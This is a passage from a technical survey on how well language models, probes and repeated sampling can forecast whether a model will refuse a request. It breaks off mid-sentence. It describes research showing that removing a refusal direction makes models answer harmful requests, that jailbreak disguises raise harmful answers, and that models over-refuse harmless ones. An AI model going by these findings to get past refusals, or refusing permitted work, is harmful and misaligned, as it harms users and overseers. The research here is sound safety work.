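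All four models predicted least accurately when a request drew a mixture of refusals and compliance, partly because of the study's design. If a model refused one of three wordings, a forecaster that makes the same forecast for all three can be right about at most two of them, or 67%. GPT-5.2 scored close to that limit, at 66.0% and 69.1%. The Claude models scored 75% to 79%, which suggests that they anticipated some of the effect of wording.

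Gondil also reports that sensitivity (d′) falls by 40% to 75% near the boundary. For GPT-5.2 it falls from 1.78 for requests the model consistently answered to 0.51 for those it usually answered. But the 1.78 does not measure sensitivity, because the model never refused any of the three wordings of a consistently answered request, so there were no refusals to predict. The correction then sets the hit rate to 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, and z(0.5) is 0, so the d′ of about 1.8 comes entirely from the false-alarm rate of 3.6%. Accuracy does fall near the boundary, but the two d′ values are not comparable.

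Gondil also reports that almost no requests had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concludes that models mostly either comply or refuse almost every time. But three answers to a request can only give a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, none of which is in that range. The single reported exception, a question about explosives that Sonnet 4.5 refused half the time, must have had a different number of answers.

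A request with a true refusal rate of 50% would usually have a measured rate of 1/3 or 2/3, but one time in four all its answers would be the same. Between 32 and 38 of the 300 requests fell into the two middle groups for the Claude models, and 75 did for GPT-5.2. Some of these could easily have true rates near 50%, but finding out how many would require many more answers per request.

### How much the labelling rule matters

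The question in the prompt, "Will you refuse to answer this request?", doesn't specify whether a partial refusal counts. When Gondil counted only full refusals, the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's, which barely changed. The Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with another part, while Llama tends to either decline or help with the whole request.

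Under the stricter rule for counting refusals, GPT-5.2's forecasts were less accurate than always predicting compliance, which would have scored at least 60%. GPT-5.2 had complied with about 60% of the requests under the original rule, and a stricter definition of refusal can only raise that share. Asking GPT-5.2 in these words is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will give any help at all.

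Changing the rule has a much larger effect than changing the judge. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, two judge models applying the same rule agreed on 95.2% of the answers that both labelled. The second judge failed to label some answers for safety reasons. Gondil checked the automatic classifier on 100 answers and reports perfect agreement on clearly safe requests, which are the easiest to label.

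Matching phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a poor substitute for using a judge model to detect refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared both methods with human labels for the answers to 50 harmful requests. Phrase matching found only 36% of the refusals, while a model trained to judge safety found 84%. Phrase matching probably worked better on older models. Of GPT-4o's curt refusals in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 72% were identical, but newer models give reasons and vary their wording.

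The effect of a disputed category also depends on how common it is. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, whereas Reuter and Schulze count it as refusal. Only 21 of ChatGPT's 1,706 answers were of this kind, so switching rules would barely change the share of refusals. But if the 215 answers that addressed a different, more acceptable question than the one asked counted as compliance, that share would fall from 38% to 25%.

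### Self-knowledge or a judgement of harm

A model that predicts its own refusals well may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. Or it may just recognise harmful requests and know that models like it usually refuse them. Gondil takes the high sensitivity as a sign of introspection, but does not test whether one model can predict another's refusals, which could separate the two explanations.

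A rule that uses only the harm levels Gondil assigned in advance gives a rough comparison for Sonnet 4's forecasts. The rule predicts refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest. The refusal rates of 0.3% for borderline requests and 57% for likely harmful ones fit Sonnet 4 but not GPT-5.2, which refused about 360 wordings, more than the top two levels contain. If Sonnet 4 also refused every clearly harmful request and answered everything below the borderline level, the rule would have been right about 93% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Sonnet 4's own forecasts.

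This comparison favors the rule, because the rule's cut-off was set with knowledge of the results. It also hides how the errors differ by type of request. On likely harmful requests, Sonnet 4 was wrong 21% of the time and the rule 43%, so the model's predictions reflected information that the level did not contain. Sonnet 4 lost this advantage on borderline requests, where it was wrong about 9% of the time, mostly because it predicted a refusal and then complied. Always predicting compliance on those requests would have been wrong 0.3% of the time.

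There is some evidence that the models had information about their own strictness. On the same 900 wordings, GPT-5.2 predicted about 350 refusals and made about 360, while Sonnet 4.5 predicted about 230 and made about 236. A single shared notion of harm would not produce such different forecasts. Still, each model could have made its forecast by judging harm the same way it does when answering, without using any information about itself. The prompt encourages this because it includes a request for a harm rating along with the forecast.

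### One model predicting another

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual test for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to answer questions about what it would do, such as "What would be the second character of your response?", and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If both models learn only from the examples, the second should predict the first as well as the first predicts itself.

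Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its forecasts then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

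They suggest that the model internally simulates the start of its own answer and works out the property from that. This would explain why the method failed for properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story. A refusal is a property of a whole answer, but an ordinary chat model often settles it in the first few words, so such a simulation might predict it. However, a model had no advantage in predicting itself when the task was closer to refusal, namely predicting whether the model would give in when a user questioned its answer or hinted at another. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

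Later studies disagree about how to interpret the original result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, so each could predict itself better than the other can without any introspection. It therefore compares each model with another that has nearly identical knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others. It attributes this to the learned concepts that the predicting model and the predicted model share when they are the same model, and does not treat it as proof that the model monitors its own processing.

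*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) requires a model to beat another model that has the same outside information. In its test, models guessed the temperature at which they had written a sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, models guess their own temperature no better than they guess other models' temperatures.

Two experiments from August 2026 repeated the cross-training test on more varied behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own responses and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, included safety prompts and compared every forecast with a baseline based only on how often each outcome occurs. They found no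 consistent advantage for self-prediction. A Qwen model could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself, although Qwen and an open OpenAI model each had an advantage in predicting themselves in one task.

In earlier experiments, models appeared to introspect when they correctly predicted labels computed from their own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a classifier with access only to the input could do the same. They also argue that real introspection requires a model to represent its own states as such, not just use them. Someone who only wants a forecast can ignore that requirement, but the classifier result still matters, because if the input is enough, an outside classifier that needs little compute may predict as well as the model does.

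The evidence on the other side includes *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which asked models to explain their behaviour and measured how much the explanations helped other models predict it. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even when those models were stronger.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict its own refusals. Each request came with a system prompt describing the user's role, and the model had to say whether it would still refuse or comply without that description. The correct answers came from the model's behaviour before training. Training changed that behaviour slightly, even though part of the training was designed to prevent this. In test cases where the old and new behaviour called for different answers, the model described its new behaviour 63% of the time, although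 it had been trained only on answers based on the old behaviour.

An outsider trained on the same answers would have had no obvious way of knowing about the change, so this is the best evidence so far that a model's forecasts of its own refusals use something other than the request. The effect was weaker than in two other tasks, where the figures were 79% for following a user's hint and 82% for judging a story more kindly when it is told in the first person. It also disappeared when Guo and colleagues left out the part of the training that kept the behaviour stable.

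For the large commercial models, the question is still open. Gondil's requests would suit a cross-prediction test, because GPT-5.2 refused at least 120 wordings that Sonnet 4.5 answered. If forecasts for both models were correct on those wordings, a general sense of harm could not explain them.

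## Forecasts from the model's internal activity before the first word

A model's written forecast of its own refusals may not be based on whatever later makes it refuse. A probe avoids this problem because it uses the activations the model produces while processing the actual request.

### Building a probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model over a request, stop before it writes anything, and record the activations at the last token. That position can carry information from everything before it. In Qwen3-1.7B, the small model used in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, this gives 2,048 numbers at each of 29 depths.
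2. Let the model answer, and label the answer 1 for refusal or 0 for compliance.
3. Do this for several hundred requests, then fit a logistic regression to the results.
4. Test the fitted probe on requests that played no part in the fitting.

The logistic regression has one weight per activation. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

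A weighted sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

The last step matters because there are often more activations than training requests. With 2,048 weights and 500 requests, the regression can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Different wordings of one request should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set, or the probe can score well by matching test requests to their reworded versions in training. The layer should be chosen on separate data too, since picking the best of 29 layers by test score overstates the probe's performance.

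### What Ashok and May forecast

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, applied this method to a wide range of behaviours. Most of their experiments used activations from layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated some with Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and compared Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes did better on the larger models.

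The main test used classification tasks in which the model writes an explanation before its answer. For example, when asked whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, Llama wrote a couple of sentences about what these cells do and then chose "resorb". The probe had to forecast that choice before the explanation began. If the probe was confident, the system returned the forecast and skipped the explanation. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation and answer as usual.

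Across 27 datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average, and the system's answers were at most 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the model's own. When the probe mispredicted the model's answer, the model was more likely to have been wrong anyway, so a wrong forecast often didn't reduce accuracy. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show how often the forecasts were wrong.

Three experiments are relevant to refusals because the model could decline to answer. Two used questions that may have no answer, and the third used malicious and benign requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. The probe made a forecast only when its confidence was high, which was for just over 15% of requests in one set of questions, 44% in the other and 83% in WildJailbreak. More than 90% of these forecasts were right.

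The WildJailbreak result is the strongest but the hardest to interpret, because Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse malicious requests. If the model mostly followed this instruction, a probe that only detected malicious requests would have scored almost as well as one that forecast refusal.

Other behaviours were harder to forecast. Probes for whether the model would express low confidence typically made a forecast for only about 4% of questions. On one of three datasets, the probe for errors in a structured data format was never confident enough to make a forecast. Accuracy also fell slightly as outputs got longer. Probes did little better than chance at forecasting whether the model's answer would be incorrect, which Ashok and May attribute to the model lacking the necessary knowledge. Refusal should be easier to forecast in this respect, since it depends on the model's dispositions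 and not on facts it lacks.

The NeurIPS version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* adds that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) by 91%. That figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a system that blocked every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

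Ashok and May describe their forecasts as having provable error bounds, based on a technique called conformal prediction. It starts with a calibration set of n requests that the probe has not seen and whose outcomes are known. Each gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the probe gave to what actually happened. A high score means a bad forecast. To allow an error rate of α, the forecaster sorts the scores from low to high and takes as its threshold the score at position

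k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 calibration requests and an allowed error rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.70. For a new request, the forecaster lists every outcome with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

| Probe's probability of refusal | Outcomes listed |
| --- | --- |
| 85% | Refusal |
| 60% | Refusal, compliance |
| 10% | Compliance |

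The list will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time, provided the new request comes from the same source as the other 99. The new request's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the true outcome. This holds even if the probe is very inaccurate, though the list will then usually contain both outcomes.

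But those useless lists count as correct under the guarantee. If 85 of every 100 requests get both outcomes, ten of the other 15 forecasts could be wrong without violating it. The guarantee also averages over all kinds of request, so the forecaster could be wrong about every borderline request, provided that these are no more than 10% of the total and it is right about the rest. Finally, it averages over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 99, the true rate of correct forecasts could easily be 87% or 93%.

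In the preprint, Ashok and May use a different threshold, the lowest confidence cut-off for which at least 90% of the validation forecasts that pass it are right. This measures how often the probe is right when it makes a forecast, which is more useful to know, but it does not guarantee that success rate on new requests. If 30 validation forecasts pass the cut-off and 28 are right, the measured rate is 93%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 99%. Requiring the lower end of that range to exceed 90%, with a correction for trying several cut-offs, would give a guarantee but far fewer forecasts.

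Neither kind of guarantee holds when new requests differ from the calibration set. The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the 100 requests were equally likely to arrive in any order. This condition fails if users turn to a new topic, if the developer updates the model, or if an attacker searches for requests that the probe misjudges. If 40% of requests on the new topic have scores above 0.70, the list omits the true outcome for that 40%. The probe's output doesn't show these omissions, because computing a score requires knowing what the model did.

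Such failures can be hard to notice. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* that a shift in the data damages calibration and thresholds before it damages the ranking of requests. They also cite earlier safety classifiers whose AUC fell from 0.85 to chance while their average confidence fell by only 14%. A developer can restore the guarantee by running the model on a fresh sample of the new requests and recalibrating, but this doesn't help against attackers who keep adapting.

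### One direction for refusal

A logistic regression measures how far the activations lie along a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. There is a good reason to expect such a simple measure to work for refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

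r = average activations (harmful) − average activations (harmless).

Removing the component along the direction r from the activations at every layer and token made chat models answer many harmful instructions that they had refused. Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions. Activity along r therefore affects whether the models refuse, rather than only correlating with refusal.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals based on safety or content policy resembled one another more than they resembled refusals made because the model lacked an ability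 or the request was unclear. However, pushing the activations along any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

A forecaster needs only one direction that tracks the outcome, even if several exist. But a probe fitted to safety refusals may miss refusals with a different cause.

A more serious complication is that r comes from comparing harmful requests, which the models mostly refused, with harmless ones, which they mostly answered. The comparison alone therefore can't show whether r represents harm or refusal.

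### Why a probe for harm is not a probe for refusal

To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at the cases where they come apart, namely harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They also compared two positions in the prompt. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn, so the last token of the request is not the last token of the prompt. The activations at these two positions grouped the unusual cases differently:

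| Request and outcome | At the last token of the request, closer to | At the last token of the prompt, closer to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations thus reflected harm at the end of the request and the coming refusal a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues reported that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama 2 were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A probe placed a few tokens too early could therefore measure harm instead of refusal.

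An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports this distinction. They gave a model a harmless request, then asked it whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the model's activations along the harm direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on LessWrong, a commenter objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be shallow, mostly prompting the model to write words associated with refusal. A probe on that direction may therefore work better when responses are labelled by whether they explicitly decline than by whether the user got what they wanted. *HARC* (2026) also treats harm and refusal as separable directions, and proposes training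 that ties them together. If that training became common, a probe for harm would predict refusal better.

Luo and colleagues tested a harm score as a forecast of outcomes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 harmful requests, each both plainly and inside a disguise, such as a standard jailbreak template. The disguises raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27. The harm score still separated harmful from benign requests fairly well, with an AUC of 0.803, down from 0.936 without the disguises.

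Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, though, those that drew a harmful answer tended to have lower harm scores than those that didn't. When one request of each kind was paired, the one that drew a harmful answer had the higher score only 22% of the time. This is probably because the model refuses requests it represents as blatantly harmful, so the ones it answers tend to be those it represents as milder. A filter based on the score blocked only 14.8% of the requests that would have drawn a harmful answer, compared with 42.5% of those that wouldn't have.

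Reversing the ranking gives an AUC of 0.78 for forecasting that the answer will not be harmful. If most of those harmless answers were refusals, the harm score forecast refusal moderately well on this test, even though it poorly predicted which attacks would succeed. The signal of safety concern in the clinical requests described earlier would have been less useful for forecasting refusal.

Probes predict refusal better when trained on what the model actually did. When Luo and colleagues trained one this way on the same internal features, the AUC on disguised harmful requests rose to 0.930. With randomly shuffled labels it fell to 0.497, so the probe wasn't simply memorising. The probe scored 0.875 on a type of disguise missing from its training data. On WildJailbreak it scored 0.725, a modest improvement over the 0.651 scored by a classifier that used only word frequencies.

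Studies differ on whether refusal can be detected before the first word. *What the model knows but does not say* found that signs of an intention to refuse were largely absent while the model read a request and appeared only as it wrote the answer. That conclusion rests on 20 harmful requests and on a method that translates activations into sentences. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a probe fitted to outcomes might detect a signal that those sentences omit.

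### Models that reason before they answer

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* ran the fixed-reasoning experiment described earlier on four open models, using 1,946 requests. Each model generated five reasoning texts for each request and five answers for each reasoning text. Fixing the reasoning had the strongest effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers to a given reasoning text hardly varied.

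For some requests, the outcome depended on the first sentence of the model's reasoning. Asked about identity theft, a distilled DeepSeek model (a small model trained to imitate a larger one) almost always complied when its reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but refused all 15 times when it began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". The software draws that sentence at random, so the best available forecast before the reasoning started would be a refusal rate, not a reliable prediction of whether the model would refuse in a given run.

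The experimenters chose these requests because their outcomes depended heavily on the reasoning. Many other requests were refused every time, and in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome emerged more gradually. Reasoning may also change individual outcomes without much changing the overall rate. Li and colleagues found that turning reasoning on changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

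Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) made the most direct comparison of early and late forecasts in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning. They then used a logistic regression on these activations to forecast whether the final answer would be safe. Because every request was harmful, the regression could not improve its forecasts by telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

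Chan and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of forecast refusals that were actual refusals) and recall (the share of actual refusals that the probe forecast).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A probe with 50% precision and 50% recall scores 50 on a 0–100 scale. Random guessing at the base rate scored 27 on the benchmark used here.

For one 7-billion-parameter model, a probe fitted on finished reasoning had an F1 score of about 50 before the model had done any reasoning. The score rose steadily to between 75 and 80 when the probe had access to all the reasoning, so the activations held some information about the outcome from the start, but much of it emerged during the reasoning. Probes fitted to make early forecasts did worse, scoring 35 to 40 when they had at most five sentences of reasoning and the answer was still far away.

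The probe also beat forecasters that read the reasoning as text. On three benchmarks it scored 69 to 74, while the text classifiers and GPT-4.1-nano scored between 32 and 65. In a smaller test with 60 examples, it outscored GPT-4.1 and a group of seven computer science graduate students. The students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they relied on irrelevant features such as length. The reasoning often misled readers because it described a request as illegal before the model went on to fulfil it.

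A forecast made during the reasoning can also become wrong by the time the model answers. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, applied a refusal probe to every token of the reasoning. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, so a forecast made halfway through would have wrongly predicted refusal. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

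However, this probe has the weakness that Zhao and colleagues' work exposes. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of blatantly harmful requests and ordinary answers to everyday ones. The high values midway through the reasoning might therefore mean only that the model was processing something harmful, not that it was about to refuse.

Studies of decisions other than refusal have not established when a model decides. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes forecast whether a model would use an external tool before it had written any reasoning. Changing the activations along the direction they found reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decline to act, reports that the decision formed late in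 the reasoning. It also warns that activations recorded after the reasoning may only repeat what the model has just written. Such activations can still be used to forecast the decision, but they are a problem for explaining it.

### How far the results extend

All these experiments used open models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Ashok and May found that probes improve with model size, which is encouraging, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and outsiders can't repeat the test on closed commercial models. Chan and colleagues studied models whose further training in mathematics had eroded their refusals. A model with thorough safety training might be more consistent and so easier to forecast, or its rare failures might be harder to find.

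Test sets are a bigger concern. Yin and colleagues' probe was over 95% accurate at telling refusals of harmful requests from answers to everyday ones, but a list of alarming words might do nearly as well on such a test. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, a LessWrong post, found that high AUCs on familiar data were often misleading because probes could rely on superficial wording, and that different kinds of harm had related but distinct directions. Zhao and colleagues found the same variation for harm but more consistent refusal directions across topics, which is another reason to train a probe on outcomes. Probes may also be less reliable in other languages, since the original evidence for a single refusal direction was in English, as *Minionese* points out.

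Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have found a correlation rather than a cause. A forecaster can use a correlation as long as it holds. The experiments that add or remove a direction show that some directions affect refusal, but a logistic regression uses anything that separates its training examples, including topic and style. If the probe relies on those, its forecasts will fail when the topic or style changes, even if the mechanism behind the refusals stays the same.

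Most of these probes also forecast only two outcomes, refusal or compliance. Yin and colleagues exclude ambiguous answers, but GPT-5's training encourages partial refusals that also offer safer help. A probe trained on curt refusals might classify such an answer as compliance, or it might detect the refusal and miss the help.

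## Repeated sampling and requests with no fixed outcome

When a forecast is wrong, the forecaster may have misjudged the request, or the model may have given the less likely of two possible answers. A study that collects one answer per request can't distinguish these cases. Several researchers have therefore put the same requests to the same models many times.

### Twenty answers to each request

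Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026.

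Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's answers that have the most common label. One request for copyrighted text drew 11 partial answers, 7 full ones and 2 refusals, so its index was 11/20 = 0.55. A request "flips" if its label changes at least once. The table shows results for five answers at a fixed temperature.

| Model | Flipped at temperature 0 | Flipped at temperature 1 | Mean index at 0 | Mean index at 1 |
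| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.985 | 0.926 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.967 | 0.945 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.972 | 0.932 |

Over all 20 answers, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. But flip rates rise with the number of answers. If a model complies with a request 2% of the time, five answers have about a 10% chance of including both outcomes, since 1 − 0.98⁵ is 0.096. With 20 answers the chance is 33%, but a forecaster who always predicts refusal for this request is right 98% of the time.

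Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip rate over 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting them as compliance lowered it to 17.8%.

The unstable requests clustered in certain topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material had an index below 0.8, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests with words such as "bomb" or "kill" had steadier outcomes. A logistic regression on features such as word length and the number of alarming words predicted which requests would be unstable with an AUC of 0.73, so a forecaster can partly identify unreliable forecasts in advance.

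### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, Llama gave five identical texts for only 73% of Larsen's requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for 18%. The seed should make no difference at this setting, because the software always takes the most likely token.

Rounding makes this possible. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, their sums also depend on the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

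The order changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argue that the calculation can repeat exactly for a given batch, but a request may be put in a different batch each time. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that results vary mainly because the load on the server, and hence the batch size, varies.

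Most of these differences in text don't change whether the model refuses. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of answers were identical when the experimenters repeated a run at temperature zero, but the refusal label changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so the overall refusal rates barely moved.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, isolated the effect of batching by varying the batch size from 1 to 32. In three small models, changing the batch size genuinely changed the outcome about 0.16% of the time. Across 15 models the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%, although that scoring relied on matching phrases. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected flips, 22 recurred with ordinary software and none with software designed to give the same result at every batch size.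 *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports a similar result for test questions with right and wrong answers, but storing some of the model's numbers at lower precision still changed 3% to 4% of the outcomes.

Individual requests can have no fixed outcome even when the average is low. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* reports that GPT-5.1 Chat, when asked to score a pseudo-scientific statement at temperature zero, refused in 6 of 20 runs in one test and 3 of 20 in another. Outsiders cannot tell whether batching or something else in OpenAI's service caused the variation.

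### Mistakes by the judge

Some flips come from the judge that labels the answers. Larsen checked this on requests where a model gave five identical answers at temperature zero. The judge, Claude, still labeled the identical answers inconsistently for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5. So judge noise caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero, and possibly more where the answers differed in wording. Claude ran at temperature 1, which probably contributed.

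Kadadekar found a larger problem with automatic scoring. Of 63 apparent flips, a manual review confirmed only 17. Most of the others were artefacts, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer had not recognised. One person did this review, so the corrected rate is uncertain.

Random errors by the judge limit how well any forecaster can score. If a judge mislabels 2% of answers at random, a model that always refuses will appear to comply 2% of the time, and a perfect forecaster will score 98%. Consistent errors bias the measured refusal rate without causing flips. Jordan used two judges for each answer and compared their shared verdicts with a person's. The judges' verdict differed from the person's on 8 of 89 answers, and in 7 of those the judges labeled the answer a full or partial refusal while the person labeled it compliance.

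### Small changes of wording

Rewording a request can affect whether a model refuses more than sampling another answer to the same wording does. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose between a gamble and a sure option. In a task about the model's autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. (A separate safety filter may have produced these refusals.) If each order is equally common, a forecaster who knows the order can be right at most 94% of the time. The overall refusal rate is 45%, so a forecaster who doesn't know the order can be right at most 55% of the time.

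Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get past the safety training. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the exact wording tested, and a forecaster who knows only the topic has to average over wordings.

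### Repeated requests to stronger models

Larsen warns that larger or commercial models may behave differently. In the closest thing to a replication on stronger models, Jordan sent 7,664 requests to six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model refused a request that was not openly harmful, Jordan collected four more answers to that request from the same model. This produced 4,518 pairs of a model and a request, of which 399 (about 9%) drew a mixture of refusals and other answers. The number of such requests per model ranged from 9 for GPT-5.6 sol to 144 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

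Sampling four answers per request misses many requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time will refuse it all four times with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. The true share of these requests with no fixed outcome is therefore probably well above 9%. But the sample excludes requests that the models answered the first time, and they may answer most of those every time.

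In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled GPT-4o and three open models up to 100 times on each of about 225 requests. Some requests drew both refusals and compliance, even at temperature zero. Models that looked similar after three answers per request sometimes had failure rates that differed by a factor of two.

Averaged over many requests, the expected share of failures is the same with three answers per request as with 100, so Broadwater's conclusion that small samples systematically underestimate the failure rate is misleading. For a particular request, three answers often include no failures even when the true rate is above zero. The number of requests that fail at least once therefore grows with more answers.

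### The ceiling on point prediction

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p, and the forecaster knows p exactly but not what the random draws will be. If the forecaster predicts refusal with probability q, then

P(correct) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If a model refuses a request with probability p, the best strategy is always to predict refusal when p is above 0.5, which is right with probability p, and always to predict compliance when p is below 0.5, which is right with probability 1 − p. No forecaster can therefore be right with probability greater than max(p, 1 − p), however much they know about the model.

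Suppose that 90% of requests have refusal rates of either 2% or 98%, and that the other 10% have a rate of 60%. The ceiling is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%.

The small group of requests with a rate of 60% accounts for 4 percentage points of the unavoidable 5.8% error rate. A forecaster who scores 94% on the whole set therefore has almost no room to improve. Requests with no fixed outcome may also account for some of the errors that Gondil found near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

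Larsen's index at a fixed temperature is a rough estimate of this ceiling, because it is the share of answers that the best constant forecast for each request would get right. At temperature 1 it averaged 92.6% for Llama and 96.4% for Gemma. Always predicting refusal would have scored only about 79% for either model across all temperatures, so a forecaster could do much better than that. Judge noise biases the index downwards, while having only five answers biases it upwards. For example, a request with a 50% refusal rate will have an average index of 69%, because the more common label in a small sample usually makes up more than half of it.

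The ceiling on prediction accuracy depends on how the developer runs the model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes a method that runs some requests at temperature zero before any random sampling begins, so a refusal at that stage is the same for every seed. This raises the ceiling without changing the model.

### Rates have no such ceiling

For a request with a refusal rate of 60%, a forecast of 60% is exactly right, and repeated runs can check it as precisely as anyone likes. The standard error of a rate measured from n independent answers is

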